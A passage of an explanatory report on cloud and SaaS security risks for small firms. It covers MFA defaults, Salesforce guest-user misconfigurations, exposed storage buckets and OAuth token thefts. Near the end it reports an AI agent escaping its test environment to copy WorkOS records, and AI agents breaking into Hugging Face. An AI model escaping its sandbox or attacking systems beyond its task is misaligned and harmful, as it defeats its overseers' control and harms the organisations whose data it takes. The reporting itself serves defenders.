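It also shows that MFA can be on and still fail. On the worst day, attackers got into accounts at 23 businesses. Eight had no MFA policy, and the other 15 had written their own policies and left gaps. Some required MFA only for administrators or certain applications, some exempted logins that appeared to come from particular places, and two had left the policy in a test mode that records logins without blocking any. The attackers used an older sign-in method that doesn't require a second proof of identity, and these policies did not cover it. Microsoft's basic package doesn't offer customers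 these choices; they can only turn it on or off.

Microsoft (2026) reports that phishing messages written with AI have persuaded as many as 54% of recipients to click, compared with about 12% for more traditional ones. Since September 2026, the company has been replacing weaker kinds of MFA by making passkeys the default. A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer, so there is no password or code for a fake page to collect. Customers pay nothing extra unless they want to keep using text messages.

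### The Snowflake intrusions

The 2024 intrusions at Snowflake show the risk of requiring only a password by default. The earliest evidence of the campaign is from 14 April 2024, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks*. The attackers used passwords that malware had copied from infected computers. Some of the infections dated back to 2020, according to SC Magazine UK's *The Snowflake breach*, and some of the computers belonged to contractors who used them for client work and had downloaded pirated software onto them. The passwords still worked years later, and the accounts had no MFA.

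Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations had been warned by June 2024 that they were potentially exposed. Fewer were confirmed as victims. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, found that the attackers had accessed more than 100 customers' tenants, according to Computer Weekly. They downloaded data, demanded money and advertised the data for sale. The victims included AT&T, Ticketmaster and Santander, and the attackers made more than $2 million, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025).

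These companies could afford security specialists, and they still left MFA off. It would be unreasonable to expect an office manager to do better.

Snowflake said it had found no evidence of a flaw or breach in its platform, and Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike agreed. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Mandiant found nothing particularly novel in the attackers' methods and attributed the campaign's reach partly to "missed opportunities to further secure credentials". Customers had missed some of those opportunities, but so had Snowflake, which gave them no way to require MFA until that July. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that customers should understand their responsibilities and that vendors should make the easiest option a safe one.

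Snowflake then changed the default. Since October 2024, new accounts have required MFA for all human users.

Ending password-only logins for existing customers took much longer than Snowflake had promised. The original plan had three phases, in April, August and November 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Temporarily disabled)* records that Snowflake temporarily withdrew the first compulsory step, which it later replaced. In May 2025, Snowflake was still promising to require MFA everywhere by March 2026, including for people who log in through outside reporting tools (Snowflake, 2025), but that date also slipped.

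Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives the current timetable. Multi-factor authentication became compulsory on Snowflake's own website between September 2025 and January 2026. It became compulsory everywhere for new users on a date between May and July 2026, and for all remaining users on a date between August and October 2026. Trial accounts are exempt, as are "reader" accounts, which let outsiders see data that a customer shares.

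The last phase did begin. Keboola, whose data tools run on Snowflake, told its customers in *Snowflake Blocks All Password Authentication* (2026) that enforcement on its own Snowflake accounts would start on 7 September 2026. But customers could ask for extensions, and Snowflake does not appear to have confirmed that every account has moved. MFA would probably have stopped most of the 2024 intrusions, since they relied on passwords alone, but Snowflake does not seem to have published figures on whether break-ins have fallen, so nobody outside the company can yet measure the effect of the change.

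### Customers and accounts that defaults miss

Defaults usually reach new customers first. Microsoft's package of defaults initially left out every tenant created before October 2019. The 2022 rollout to these older tenants began with those that had no login policies of their own and weren't using old mail programs. This was a sensible way to avoid cutting off people's email, but it passed over firms that are especially exposed because their old mail programs can't use MFA.

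Microsoft's documentation also limits automatic activation in existing tenants to firms without premium licences. A firm that bought a premium licence years ago and never set it up could therefore miss the basic package. Microsoft's ready-made policies, introduced in 2023, should cover some of these firms. Microsoft adds a policy to the tenant, records what it would have blocked, and turns it on after a waiting period unless the customer opts out. The wait was first 90 days, then 45, and *Managed Policies* (2026) records a cut to 30 days in August 2026.

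Accounts that belong to programs are harder to protect because MFA doesn't work for them. A program that copies records overnight, for example, can't respond to a prompt on a phone. Microsoft's package excludes the accounts that synchronise an office's own user directory with the cloud, and its compulsory rules exclude logins designed for software. Snowflake bans passwords for programs and requires them to use cryptographic keys or similar methods. Attackers know about this gap. TechRadar's *Massive botnet is targeting Microsoft 365 accounts across the world* describes a campaign against logins between services, which do not always set off security alerts.

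Smaller vendors can be further behind. In December, Touil (2026) reported in *Resend Adds Team MFA Enforcement* that Resend, which sends email for other companies' software, had only recently begun letting administrators require MFA for their whole team. Team members who haven't set it up lose access to the dashboard after seven days, but the keys that programs use still work. Customers still have to turn the requirement on, so Resend is roughly where Snowflake was in July 2024.

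Some customers turn defaults off. More than 80% of new tenants keep Microsoft's package on, as do more than 94% of the older tenants that received it. Some of the rest have switched to stricter policies, but Microsoft does not say how many have no replacement. The agency's IT company, for example, might turn the package off so that an old office scanner can send email. Because the package allows no exceptions, this would remove the protection from all 15 staff.

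### Security features that cost extra

Making an exception for the scanner would cost money, because Conditional Access, Microsoft's tool for writing custom login rules, requires a paid licence called P1. Rules that respond to signs of a risky login require the more expensive P2, and custom rules for programs' accounts require yet another licence. A firm on the free tier can keep all the default protections and replace the scanner, pay for a licence, or turn the protections off.

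There is a reasonable case for charging for some of this. Custom rules are mainly useful to firms with somebody who can write them, and the 15 businesses that Huntress studied show how badly those rules can go wrong. The agency may be safer with a simple package than with a sophisticated tool that it sets up wrongly. The case is weaker for protections that a vendor could run without the customer's help, such as asking for more proof when a login looks suspicious, because a small firm needs no expertise to benefit from them. It is also weaker for longer storage of activity logs, which a firm of any size may need after a break-in.

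But making a feature free is not enough, as the rise from 0.7% to 1.8% shows. A free protection that is optional may help the agency little more than one it can't afford.

### Why vendors hesitate to force settings

Vendors' most persuasive reason is that a forced change can stop a customer's business from working. Keboola warned that automated jobs still using a password would fail, and scheduled its change for September to avoid disrupting customers during the summer holidays. Snowflake writes in *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) that large accounts often have many people and programs that log in through different tools, and someone has to find them all before the passwords stop working.

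Business customers expect to set their own rules. Microsoft wrote that it could impose multi-factor authentication on consumer accounts because it controlled their policies, whereas business customers controlled their own. Administrators worried about annoying their users, and many were short of money and staff.

The worry about annoying users may be exaggerated. When Microsoft required MFA for consumer accounts in 2013, many of its own teams expected people to hate it. Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80% and customer retention improved by more than 5%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed, and results for consumer accounts may not apply to business accounts. Still, they give little support to the idea that customers leave over MFA. A vendor is also less likely to lose customers if its rivals require MFA too,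 and SC Magazine UK reports that both Google Cloud and AWS have made it compulsory for at least some users.

Switching on a protection by default is much more likely to break something at a bank with hundreds of connected programs than at an agency with 15 staff and a scanner. Microsoft took this into account in 2022 by starting with simple tenants. Snowflake's published timetable has the same windows for customers of every size. A vendor could instead set an early deadline for small, simple accounts and give extra time to customers that show they need it.

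## Settings the customer must get right

Someone at the recruitment agency has to choose which of its records strangers should see, because no default can settle that. A mistake here is a misconfiguration, which is a customer-controlled setting that exposes data or functions even though the software works as designed.

In early 2026, criminals used mistakes like this to copy data from companies that run websites on Salesforce's Experience Cloud, which lets a firm build public sites and customer portals on top of its Salesforce customer database. The agency might, for example, keep its candidate records in Salesforce and use Experience Cloud for its job board.

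### The guest user and the four layers

A visitor who reads job adverts without logging in still needs permission to see them. Salesforce gives all of a site's anonymous visitors the same set of permissions, called the guest user profile. Anyone on the internet can read whatever this profile can read. Customers cannot delete the guest user, and it keeps its permissions even if the site later requires a login, as Bachrach (2026) notes in *The “City-Forum” Campaign*.

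Salesforce's *Protecting Your Data* (2026) describes four layers of access control. The software checks them in order, and a refusal at any layer ends the request. The last column shows what the agency might want.

| Layer | What it controls | Example for a job board |
|---|---|---|
| Object access | Which kinds of record a visitor can see | Job adverts, but not candidates |
| Record access | Which individual records of that kind | Open vacancies, but not drafts |
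| Field-level security | Which fields within a record | Job title and salary, but not the client's fee |
| Field value masking | Whether to hide a sensitive value in a visible record | A recruiter's mobile number |

The site's pages request records from the database in the background. The criminals' software requested far more records than any page displayed, and the database returned whatever the guest profile allowed. A candidate list could therefore be publicly accessible even though no page linked to it. An office manager who checked the job board in a private browser window would see only adverts. According to Bachrach, even restricting which pages guests can load does not necessarily prevent access to the data.

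### The thefts of early 2026

Salesforce reported the attacks on 7 March 2026. ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion, was scanning Experience Cloud sites in bulk. It used a modified version of a free tool from the security company Mandiant. The original only identifies exposed data, but the modified version also copies it.

*Salesforce guest flaws fuel large-scale data harvesting* (Williams, 2026) reports that AppOmni, a SaaS security company, had long warned its customers about this weakness. Earlier versions of the technique could extract about 2,000 records at most, but newer tools removed that limit in practice.

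Martin's *ShinyHunters ‘Breach 400 Companies’ via Salesforce Experience Cloud* reports that the extortion group ShinyHunters claims to have taken data from 300 to 400 companies, about 100 of them high-profile, and says it began in September 2025. Nobody outside the group has confirmed how many companies lost data, and Salesforce's guidance gives no count. The group's count deserves little weight because an extortion group benefits from sounding successful.

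Even names and phone numbers make later frauds more convincing. A caller who knows which job a candidate applied for could plausibly ask for bank details "for payroll". FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* warned that ShinyHunters was using the stolen data for phishing, fraudulent phone calls and extortion. FINRA oversees US brokerage firms and addressed the alert to firms of every size. It asked them to cut guest permissions to the minimum and to pass the warning to any suppliers that might use Experience Cloud. It also said that firms' existing obligations still applied.

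Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), who search for exposed systems and warn the owners, began looking for the same exposures on 1 February 2026, five weeks before Salesforce's report. *DIVD-2026-00005* (Plasmeijer, 2026) records a large scan on 10 March. More researchers joined in April to review the findings and notify organisations, and were still doing so late that month. DIVD has found personal information, customer records, support cases and documents open to anonymous visitors.

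DIVD's work shows that people independent of the vendor can detect when this kind of control fails. But they are slower than criminals because they have to judge whether each organisation meant to publish the data, then find somebody there who will act on the warning. DIVD also knew that the public lists of sites it worked from were incomplete.

### A second campaign from a single server

In August 2026 Reco, which sells SaaS monitoring, described a separate campaign against Salesforce sites and ServiceNow, whose software companies use for help desks and internal requests. Bachrach, who wrote Reco's report, traced all the activity to one server. Somebody had controlled the server since at least March 2025, but Reco cannot tell when the scanning began. The targets included banks, telecoms companies, public bodies and security companies. Reco counted more than 560,000 events from the server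 at the target with the most activity, and the campaign was still growing when Reco published its report.

Reco does not know who was responsible. It found no flaw in either platform and concluded that site owners had exposed everything the attacker retrieved.

Its account of ServiceNow shows how much the vendor's design can still matter. Public portals offered two kinds of search. The standard catalogue search checks whether the visitor has logged in before it looks at any data, so the catalogue is exposed only if someone deliberately changes the code. The standard search of help articles has no login check and relies on each customer's access rules. ServiceNow supplies a ready-made rule called "Any User", which also admits people who have not logged in. An administrator could easily read that name as "any of our staff".

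### Nine things to check

Salesforce says its investigation points to customers' settings, "not a platform security flaw". DIVD and Reco agree on that point, and neither has an obvious reason to protect Salesforce. The company recommends nine actions:

1. Cut the guest profile to the minimum, starting from no access at all.
2. Set the default outside access for every kind of record to "Private".
3. Stop guests from using public APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data.
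4. Stop guests from listing the organisation's own members.
5. Turn off self-registration unless the site needs it, because a stranger with an account may see more than a guest.
6. Check that masking covers the sensitive fields in user accounts.
7. Turn on profile filtering, which hides internal profiles from guests.
8. Show nicknames in place of users' real names.
9. Review every field that guests can read, and remove access to any that the site does not need.

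Salesforce says of the ninth that "there is no automated check for this". If guests can read five kinds of record with 60 fields each, somebody has to decide whether guests should see each of the 300 fields. They may have to look again whenever a colleague adds a field.

The four layers also overlap less than they appear to in the table. The masking tool that Salesforce recommends covers only user accounts, so candidates' phone numbers depend on the first three layers. Field-level security, in turn, does not work on the standard fields of user accounts.

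Some risky settings were Salesforce's defaults. Site members can see each other's real names unless the customer turns on nicknames. For customers whose systems went live before spring 2022, masking may leave out street addresses and mobile numbers. These two defaults probably did not cause the main thefts, since the criminals were after customer records, but they weaken the claim that customers would have been safe if they had kept the defaults.

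Experts also disagree about which step matters most. Salesforce calls the third step the "highest-impact single change" and says it closes the route that ShinyHunters used. Bachrach says the main API switch works on newer sites but has never had that effect on older ones, which are still more common and received most of the traffic in the campaign Reco examined. Bachrach would start with the rules that share records with guests. Salesforce ought to know its own product, while Reco examined real attacks but sells a tool for finding these problems. The safe course is to do both, but an office manager who read only Salesforce's advice might turn off the API switch and leave the sharing rules unchanged.

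Finding out whether anyone took the data is even harder. The detailed request logs come with a paid add-on, according to Bachrach. Without them, the agency could fix its settings and still not know whether it needed to warn its candidates.

### Why four layers may protect little better than one

Suppose each of the four layers has a 10% chance of being wrongly open on a given site, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all four are wrongly open is then 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

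Now suppose that one careless setup opens all four layers together, and that 10% of sites were set up this way. Each layer is still wrongly open on 10% of sites, but these are now the same sites, so the number exposed among 10,000 rises from one to 1,000.

Real sites presumably fall somewhere between these cases, but even a few careless setups can greatly increase the share of sites with all four layers open. If 1% of sites are set up so carelessly that every layer is open, and other mistakes are independent and common enough to keep each layer's error rate at 10%, then about 1 site in 100 has all four layers open, and nearly all of those sites are in the careless 1%.

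These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have published the real ones. But the layers are likely to fail together, because one person often sets up the whole site, and a new page stays blank until every layer lets the data through. Someone with a deadline may keep widening permissions until the records appear. By then they have opened every layer, possibly to more records than they intended.

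One closed layer is enough to stop a request, so a vendor could greatly reduce the risk by adding a layer that stays closed even if the customer carelessly leaves the others open. Amazon did this for its file storage.

### Exposed storage buckets

Amazon, Google and other cloud companies rent out file storage in containers called buckets. A customer can make a bucket public to serve website images, but if the bucket holds a database backup, that setting exposes the backup's data to anyone who finds it.

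*Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) measured how often customers exposed the wrong files. The researchers adapted password-guessing software to guess the names of storage buckets, and combined the results with names from other sources. They found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Of the public ones, 10.6% contained files that looked sensitive, such as database copies and cryptographic keys. This figure is approximate because the researchers judged the files by name, without opening them.

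Some owners resembled the recruitment agency. A travel agency had exposed more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports, and a career management startup had exposed hundreds of receipts and CVs. Cable and colleagues tried to get ten of the worst cases fixed. They received six replies, and five of the ten buckets were still public when they wrote up the results. One property management company replied that it knew about the problem but left its bucket open.

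The researchers also set up 35 decoy buckets on each of the three clouds. Strangers began probing them within 24 hours. Amazon took four months to warn the researchers that their buckets were public, and the other two companies sent no warning during the study.

In a later experiment, described in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) left 112 decoy storage buckets on Amazon's cloud for six months from February 2022. The first visitor arrived after 40 minutes. Most visits only checked whether a bucket existed, and some visitors may have been researchers. But other visitors downloaded files or tried to delete them, and in several cases someone used information from a document to try to break into a server.

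The decoy buckets that attracted the most attention were those named after companies. These were Tesla, Walmart and Tinder, so the experiment does not show how quickly anyone would find a bucket belonging to a firm of 15 people. Being little known may help such a firm somewhat, but attackers who use software to guess names in bulk can find its bucket without having heard of the firm.

### What happened after Amazon changed the default

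Buckets were already private by default, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, so customers had opened the exposed ones, whether or not they understood the result. In 2018 Amazon added a second safeguard, Block Public Access. While it is on, Amazon rejects any policy that would make the bucket public, so one careless permission can't expose the bucket unless the customer first removes the block.

The block was on by default for buckets created through Amazon's management website, but not for those created by programs and scripts. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the default would extend to all new buckets, and according to AWS (2023), it did so in every region by the end of April 2023. Existing buckets kept their settings.

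Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) gives figures from thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. Microsoft made a similar change for new Azure storage accounts in November 2023.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buckets covered by a public-access block | 73% | 79% |
| Amazon buckets that were effectively public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure storage containers that were effectively public | 5% | 2.6% |

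The Amazon figures, which look disappointing, are not a proper before-and-after comparison because the change was already in force when Datadog published its 2023 figures. Many public buckets are also public on purpose. The drop on Azure is more encouraging, though the new default is unlikely to explain all of it. Unless customers closed or deleted old public containers, the total number of containers would have had to nearly double in a year to halve the public share. Datadog's customers also pay for monitoring, so they are probably more careful than the average small firm.

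*Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that use of the blocks was levelling off by 2025. Scans by the security company Tenable between October 2024 and March 2025 found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is close to the 10.6% in *Stratosphere*, although the methods differ. The new default may well have prevented many accidents, but it did not close buckets that were already public when it took effect.

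Customers also keep unsafe defaults. Some of Microsoft's Azure AI services come with login keys that do not expire, and 97% of the Azure organisations in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) had kept this default. Datadog recommends temporary credentials because a thief can keep using a permanent key.

### Microsoft's change to Power Apps

Microsoft's Power Apps portals let people with little programming experience build public websites that display lists of records. Each list had a setting that enforced permissions, which Microsoft left off by default. If a customer left it off and also turned on a data feed, which other programs use to collect records, anyone on the internet could read the whole list. Restricting access to the underlying table did not prevent this, because the list ignored those restrictions while the setting was off.

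UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) describes how the security company found a portal in this state in May 2021 and then searched for more. It notified 47 organisations, which had together exposed 38 million records. The organisations included American Airlines, the state of Indiana and New York City's transport authority. The haulage company J.B. Hunt had exposed more than 250,000 numbers formatted like US Social Security numbers.

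Microsoft was on the list as well. One of its own exposed collections held 332,000 email addresses and employee IDs used for payroll.

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Microsoft closed the case five days later because it considered the behaviour "by design". After UpGuard began contacting the affected organisations, Microsoft warned its government cloud customers and released a tool for checking portals, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Power Apps misconfiguration exposes 38 million records*. Microsoft also turned the permission setting on by default.

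*The Microsoft Power Apps Portal Data Leak Revisited*, by Zenity, another security company, tested the repair and found that Microsoft's servers no longer supplied a feed from any list with permissions turned off, even on portals built before the change. Zenity could still turn the setting off through a programming interface, but the feed did not return the data. Customers can still make a feed public by explicitly giving anonymous visitors permission to read it.

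Zenity warned that Microsoft's change was probably breaking some customers' programs that relied on the open feeds. Amazon avoided such disruption by leaving old buckets alone, but that also left old mistakes in place. For a small firm that will never review its settings, Microsoft's approach seems better, because users soon complain about a broken feed and somebody fixes it, while an exposed list can go unnoticed for years.

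### Who is at fault

Salesforce has a reasonable case, since only the customer knows what its site should show. Salesforce's *Unauthenticated Guest User Guidelines* warn customers who let guests read records that "you expose your data to the public". With the recommended settings in place, guests cannot see any record until the customer writes a rule to share it. A customer who writes a rule that shares every candidate's record has made a mistake, and it would be odd to blame only the vendor.

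But written warnings have a poor record. Microsoft's documentation also described the danger accurately, as UpGuard acknowledged, yet dozens of organisations still exposed personal data. Several government bodies told UpGuard that security reviews of their portals had missed the problem. If those reviews missed it, a warning in a manual will do little for an agency whose office manager has never read it.

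The vendor can also see activity across customers that no single customer can. In Reco's campaign, one server used the same address to query many organisations. Each customer would have seen at most some strange log entries, and only if it had paid for the log, while the vendor could have compared traffic across all its customers. Salesforce says it has improved its detection of unusual activity and promises to notify customers when it learns of unauthorised access. It may already have blocked some of these requests, but outsiders cannot tell.

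Salesforce could also look for dangerous settings before anyone exploits them. DIVD did this from outside, with volunteers and an incomplete list of sites. Salesforce has the complete list and could see from the settings alone that guests can read a field called "Passport number". AppOmni and Reco already sell checks for data that is open to guests. Software could reduce 300 decisions to the 20 that look alarming, though a person would still need to do the final review because software cannot determine whether the agency meant to publish a phone number.

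Many phone numbers on public sites are supposed to be there, so warnings about them would often be false alarms, and customers who receive too many of those will ignore the real ones. Blocking access outright would break legitimate sites. An extra confirmation for unusually broad access, like Amazon's second lock, would avoid most of these problems because customers who meant to publish the data could still do so.

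How much blame belongs to the design depends largely on what share of customers get it wrong. Customer carelessness is a good explanation if one site in 10,000 exposes private records, but if one in ten does, something is wrong with the menus, the defaults or the names of the settings. ShinyHunters claims 300 to 400 victims, but even if that is true, the rate can't be calculated without the number of sites that use guest access. Salesforce is in the best position to calculate it. There is no exact rate for Power Apps either, but Microsoft's own teams made the same mistake as its customers, which is strong evidence of a design problem. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Power Apps Changes Following ‘Sensitive Data’ Exposure* quotes UpGuard's conclusion that it was "a better resolution to change the product" than to blame users.

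DIVD listed custom code that skips permission checks among the causes of exposure, and Salesforce has since changed at least one related default. According to the developer blog post *Secure-by-default Apex in Summer '26* (2026), new code in Salesforce's own programming language now follows the customer's record-sharing rules unless the developer specifies otherwise. This applies only to code saved under the new version, so a job board that a contractor wrote for the agency in 2021 may keep its old behaviour until somebody updates it.

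## Breaches at the provider and at connected apps

The recruitment agency could get every setting right and still lose its candidates' data, because an intruder can break into the platform or into a smaller company whose software the agency has connected to it.

### How a connected app gets its keys

Suppose the agency adds an app that books interviews. The app has to read candidates' names and email addresses in the database and write the interview times back. Handing the app's vendor a staff password would be risky, so many platforms use OAuth, a standard that FINRA describes as a way to give outside applications access without sharing login credentials. It typically works like this:

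1. A recruiter clicks "Connect" in the booking app and lands on the database's own login page.
2. The recruiter logs in, using MFA if it is on, and sees what the app wants to read or change.
3. If the recruiter agrees, the database vendor issues an access token, a digital key that lets one application act inside another without a fresh login. A refresh token usually comes with it, and the app can exchange this for a new access token when the old one expires.
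4. The booking company stores both tokens on its servers and presents the access token with every request.

Once the recruiter has logged in and approved the app, the database checks only the token. MFA protects the login, but it doesn't stop a thief who later copies the token. The thief can read whatever the recruiter allowed the app to read until the token expires or somebody cancels it.

The booking company also holds tokens for its other customers. If it has 2,000 customers, a single program can probably reach all 2,000 sets of tokens, because it has to use them. A thief who gets into that program can reach all 2,000 firms without attacking any of them directly. The separation between tenants doesn't prevent this, since each token gives valid access to its own tenant.

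### The Klue thefts of June 2026

Klue, a Vancouver company, sells software that collects information about a customer's competitors. Its Battlecards product gives salespeople short reference sheets and connects to the customer's sales database. Klue lists 500 customers, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

The dates below come mainly from Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, which gives the findings of the security company Klue hired, and from *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026).

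| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | An attacker adds code to Klue's integration service and collects customers' tokens |
| 12 | Salesforce warns Klue, which shuts down the affected service and replaces its tokens the same morning |
| 16 | Staff at Huntress, a Klue customer, start to receive extortion emails |
| 17 | Salesforce disables the Klue app's connection |
| 18 | Huntress publishes its own report |
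| 19 | Klue's chief executive describes the breach publicly |
| 30 | CrowdStrike completes its investigation |

The attacker got in with a key to Klue's account at GitHub, a service where companies store their code. Huntress reported that Klue had created the key to test an integration it later abandoned, but had never cancelled the key. CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker obtained it.

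The tokens gave access to many platforms, including Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Google Drive and Slack, according to FINRA's alert. The thieves used scripts to copy sales records in bulk, including business contacts, support cases and business intelligence reports. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) notes that the theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce.

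FINRA credited Klue with detecting the breach, but according to Klue's later summary, Salesforce alerted Klue. In this case, someone independent of the vendor saw a control fail. Klue then acted quickly, but the attacker had held the tokens since the day before.

Klue told customers through its support centre, direct emails and individual meetings before it told the public. Huntress advised other firms to search their inboxes and spam folders for the thieves' emails. If a small firm missed Klue's messages, its clearest warning might therefore have been an email from the thieves in its spam folder.

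### Security companies among the victims

More than a dozen organisations confirmed that the breach affected them, including the security vendors Huntress, Tanium, Recorded Future, LastPass and BeyondTrust. Even these vendors' specialists could hardly have known that Klue had left an old key active, and Klue could not have disclosed the key in a questionnaire if it had forgotten about it. More expertise at the recruitment agency would not have prevented a theft like this.

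Huntress's expertise was more useful after the theft. Within a week, it had worked out what the thieves had copied, found no sign that they had reached its products, passwords or payment data, and published its findings. An office manager would struggle to do the same and might have to rely on whatever the app's vendor reported.

Security companies are also more likely than most to notice and announce a theft, so the list of confirmed victims probably makes them look more exposed than they were. "More than a dozen" is a minimum, because some victims may not have noticed or announced a theft.

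The stolen Huntress records included the names of businesses that used its products, the prices they paid and their staff's phone numbers. A small firm could therefore appear in the stolen data without having dealt with Klue. John Snyder, who runs Net Friends, an IT company that uses Huntress, told Millward that the thieves seemed to have taken "a whole bunch of normal CRM data", meaning ordinary customer records. Snyder doesn't normally keep highly important data in such systems. The recruitment agency can't easily do the same, because it keeps the passport scans in its customer database.

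### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Ten months earlier, thieves had used a similar route through Drift, Salesloft's AI sales tool, which talks to website visitors and connects to Salesforce. Salesloft issued a security notice on 26 August 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* describes how the thieves exported customer records and searched them for passwords and keys that might open other systems.

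Elastic, a software company that used the sales tool Drift, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one email inbox was exposed through another Drift connection. A few emails in it contained credentials that might still have worked, and Elastic warned the customers concerned. An attacker could have used those credentials to take control of a customer's system, even if the customer had never used Drift.

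Customers can't prevent a theft at the company that holds their tokens, but they can limit what each token gives access to. An interview-booking app doesn't need access to passport scans, and the agency should disconnect any app it no longer uses. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, also recommends making keys work only from certain network addresses. That helps if a thief tries to use a stolen key from somewhere else, but it may not have been enough at Klue, because Salesforce traced suspicious activity to Klue's own integration service.

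### A flaw in ServiceNow

The ServiceNow portals described earlier exposed data because their owners had set the access rules too loosely. The problem in June 2026 was a flaw in ServiceNow's own software, which let part of the programming interface answer requests from people who had not logged in. Customers on a version called Australia were exposed even if they had changed nothing, while those on older versions were exposed only if they had made certain configuration changes.

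The Hacker News (2026) gives ServiceNow's timeline. A researcher confidentially reported a similar problem on 22 April. Outsiders began querying customers' data on 2 June, and customers passed on more reports over the next two days. ServiceNow changed the software for the customers it hosts on 5 June, 44 days after the April report.

ServiceNow told SecurityWeek that the people responsible appeared to be security researchers or customers doing their own research. They had told the company they were only looking for flaws to report and had not used or kept any data. Few customers could judge the attribution for themselves, and Cory Michal, security chief at AppOmni, told SC Media that it was "less clear".

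ServiceNow contacted the affected customers directly and said that the incident "was not broad", but did not say what kinds of data outsiders had read. Systems like these usually hold IT support tickets, employee records and internal documents, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*.

ServiceNow showed its first advisory only to customers who logged in, and later published a public version. SC Media also quotes a specialist named Krell, who argues that on the day a vendor releases a fix its customers can't install themselves, it should explain the flaw, its scope and how to look for signs of misuse. That level of disclosure seems a fair minimum.

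### Fireworks AI and the companies behind an AI feature

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. The recruitment agency would probably never buy from it directly. But if the agency used the AI features in Notion, a popular tool for notes and documents, some of its chats could have passed through Fireworks.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first reported that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers had stored with it, and that it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed their datasets. On 9 November it reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited number of customers, datasets and incomplete models. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

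The November notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) also describes a second intrusion. An attacker broke into an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines on 24 October. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said that tens of thousands of files were involved, some with customer data.

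Three well-known customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, though David notes that none of the public statements confirms a single intrusion behind all three:

- Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks to use. On 7 October somebody used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber learned of it two days later.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. Files in the bucket contained further credentials, and these led to a tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace distributed for about 11 hours on 29 October.
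- Notion heard about the incident on 2 November, nearly four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first intrusion. Only on 6 November did Fireworks tell it that intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of these were "unattributable". If Notion cannot tell whose chats they were, that may reduce the harm, but it also makes it difficult to warn the right people. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there, neither of which its customers could have done themselves.

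Stolen AI keys can also lead to large bills. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals take over companies' access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. A small firm that stored its own key with a provider like Fireworks could receive a bill it cannot pay, unless the AI vendor enforces a spending limit.

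### WorkOS and an escaped AI agent

WorkOS sells login systems to software companies. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* traced unauthorised access to a security researcher's AI agent. The researcher was testing the agent's hacking skills when it got out of its isolated test environment and into an internal WorkOS tool.

The breach did not need much skill. The tool was open to the internet by mistake and accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development. WorkOS had also not limited how quickly someone could request records.

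The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS's monitoring did not detect the intrusion during the first five days. An employee then noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, but the copying was already over. WorkOS began notifying customers on 2 November, eight days after the first access and three days after the employee noticed the heavy use.

The records came from sales and support systems. They included business contact details, excerpts from calls and support conversations, and a limited number of email addresses of customers' users. An independent forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible, but WorkOS cites only the researcher's own confirmation that the data was deleted.

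A larger case came to light that July, when *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described a break-in carried out entirely by AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents from a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack. Neither case required anyone to want the victim's data, so a firm that holds nothing worth stealing can't assume it is safe.

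### A thousand firms with the same risk

A shared platform changes how losses are distributed even if it doesn't change each firm's risk. Suppose 1,000 small firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing their data. They could each run their own server, with independent failures, or all rent from one platform that has a 1% chance a year of a breach exposing every tenant.

| | Separate servers | One shared platform |
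|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms hit per year | 10 | 10 |
| Usual number in a given year | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Chance that nobody is hit in a year | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
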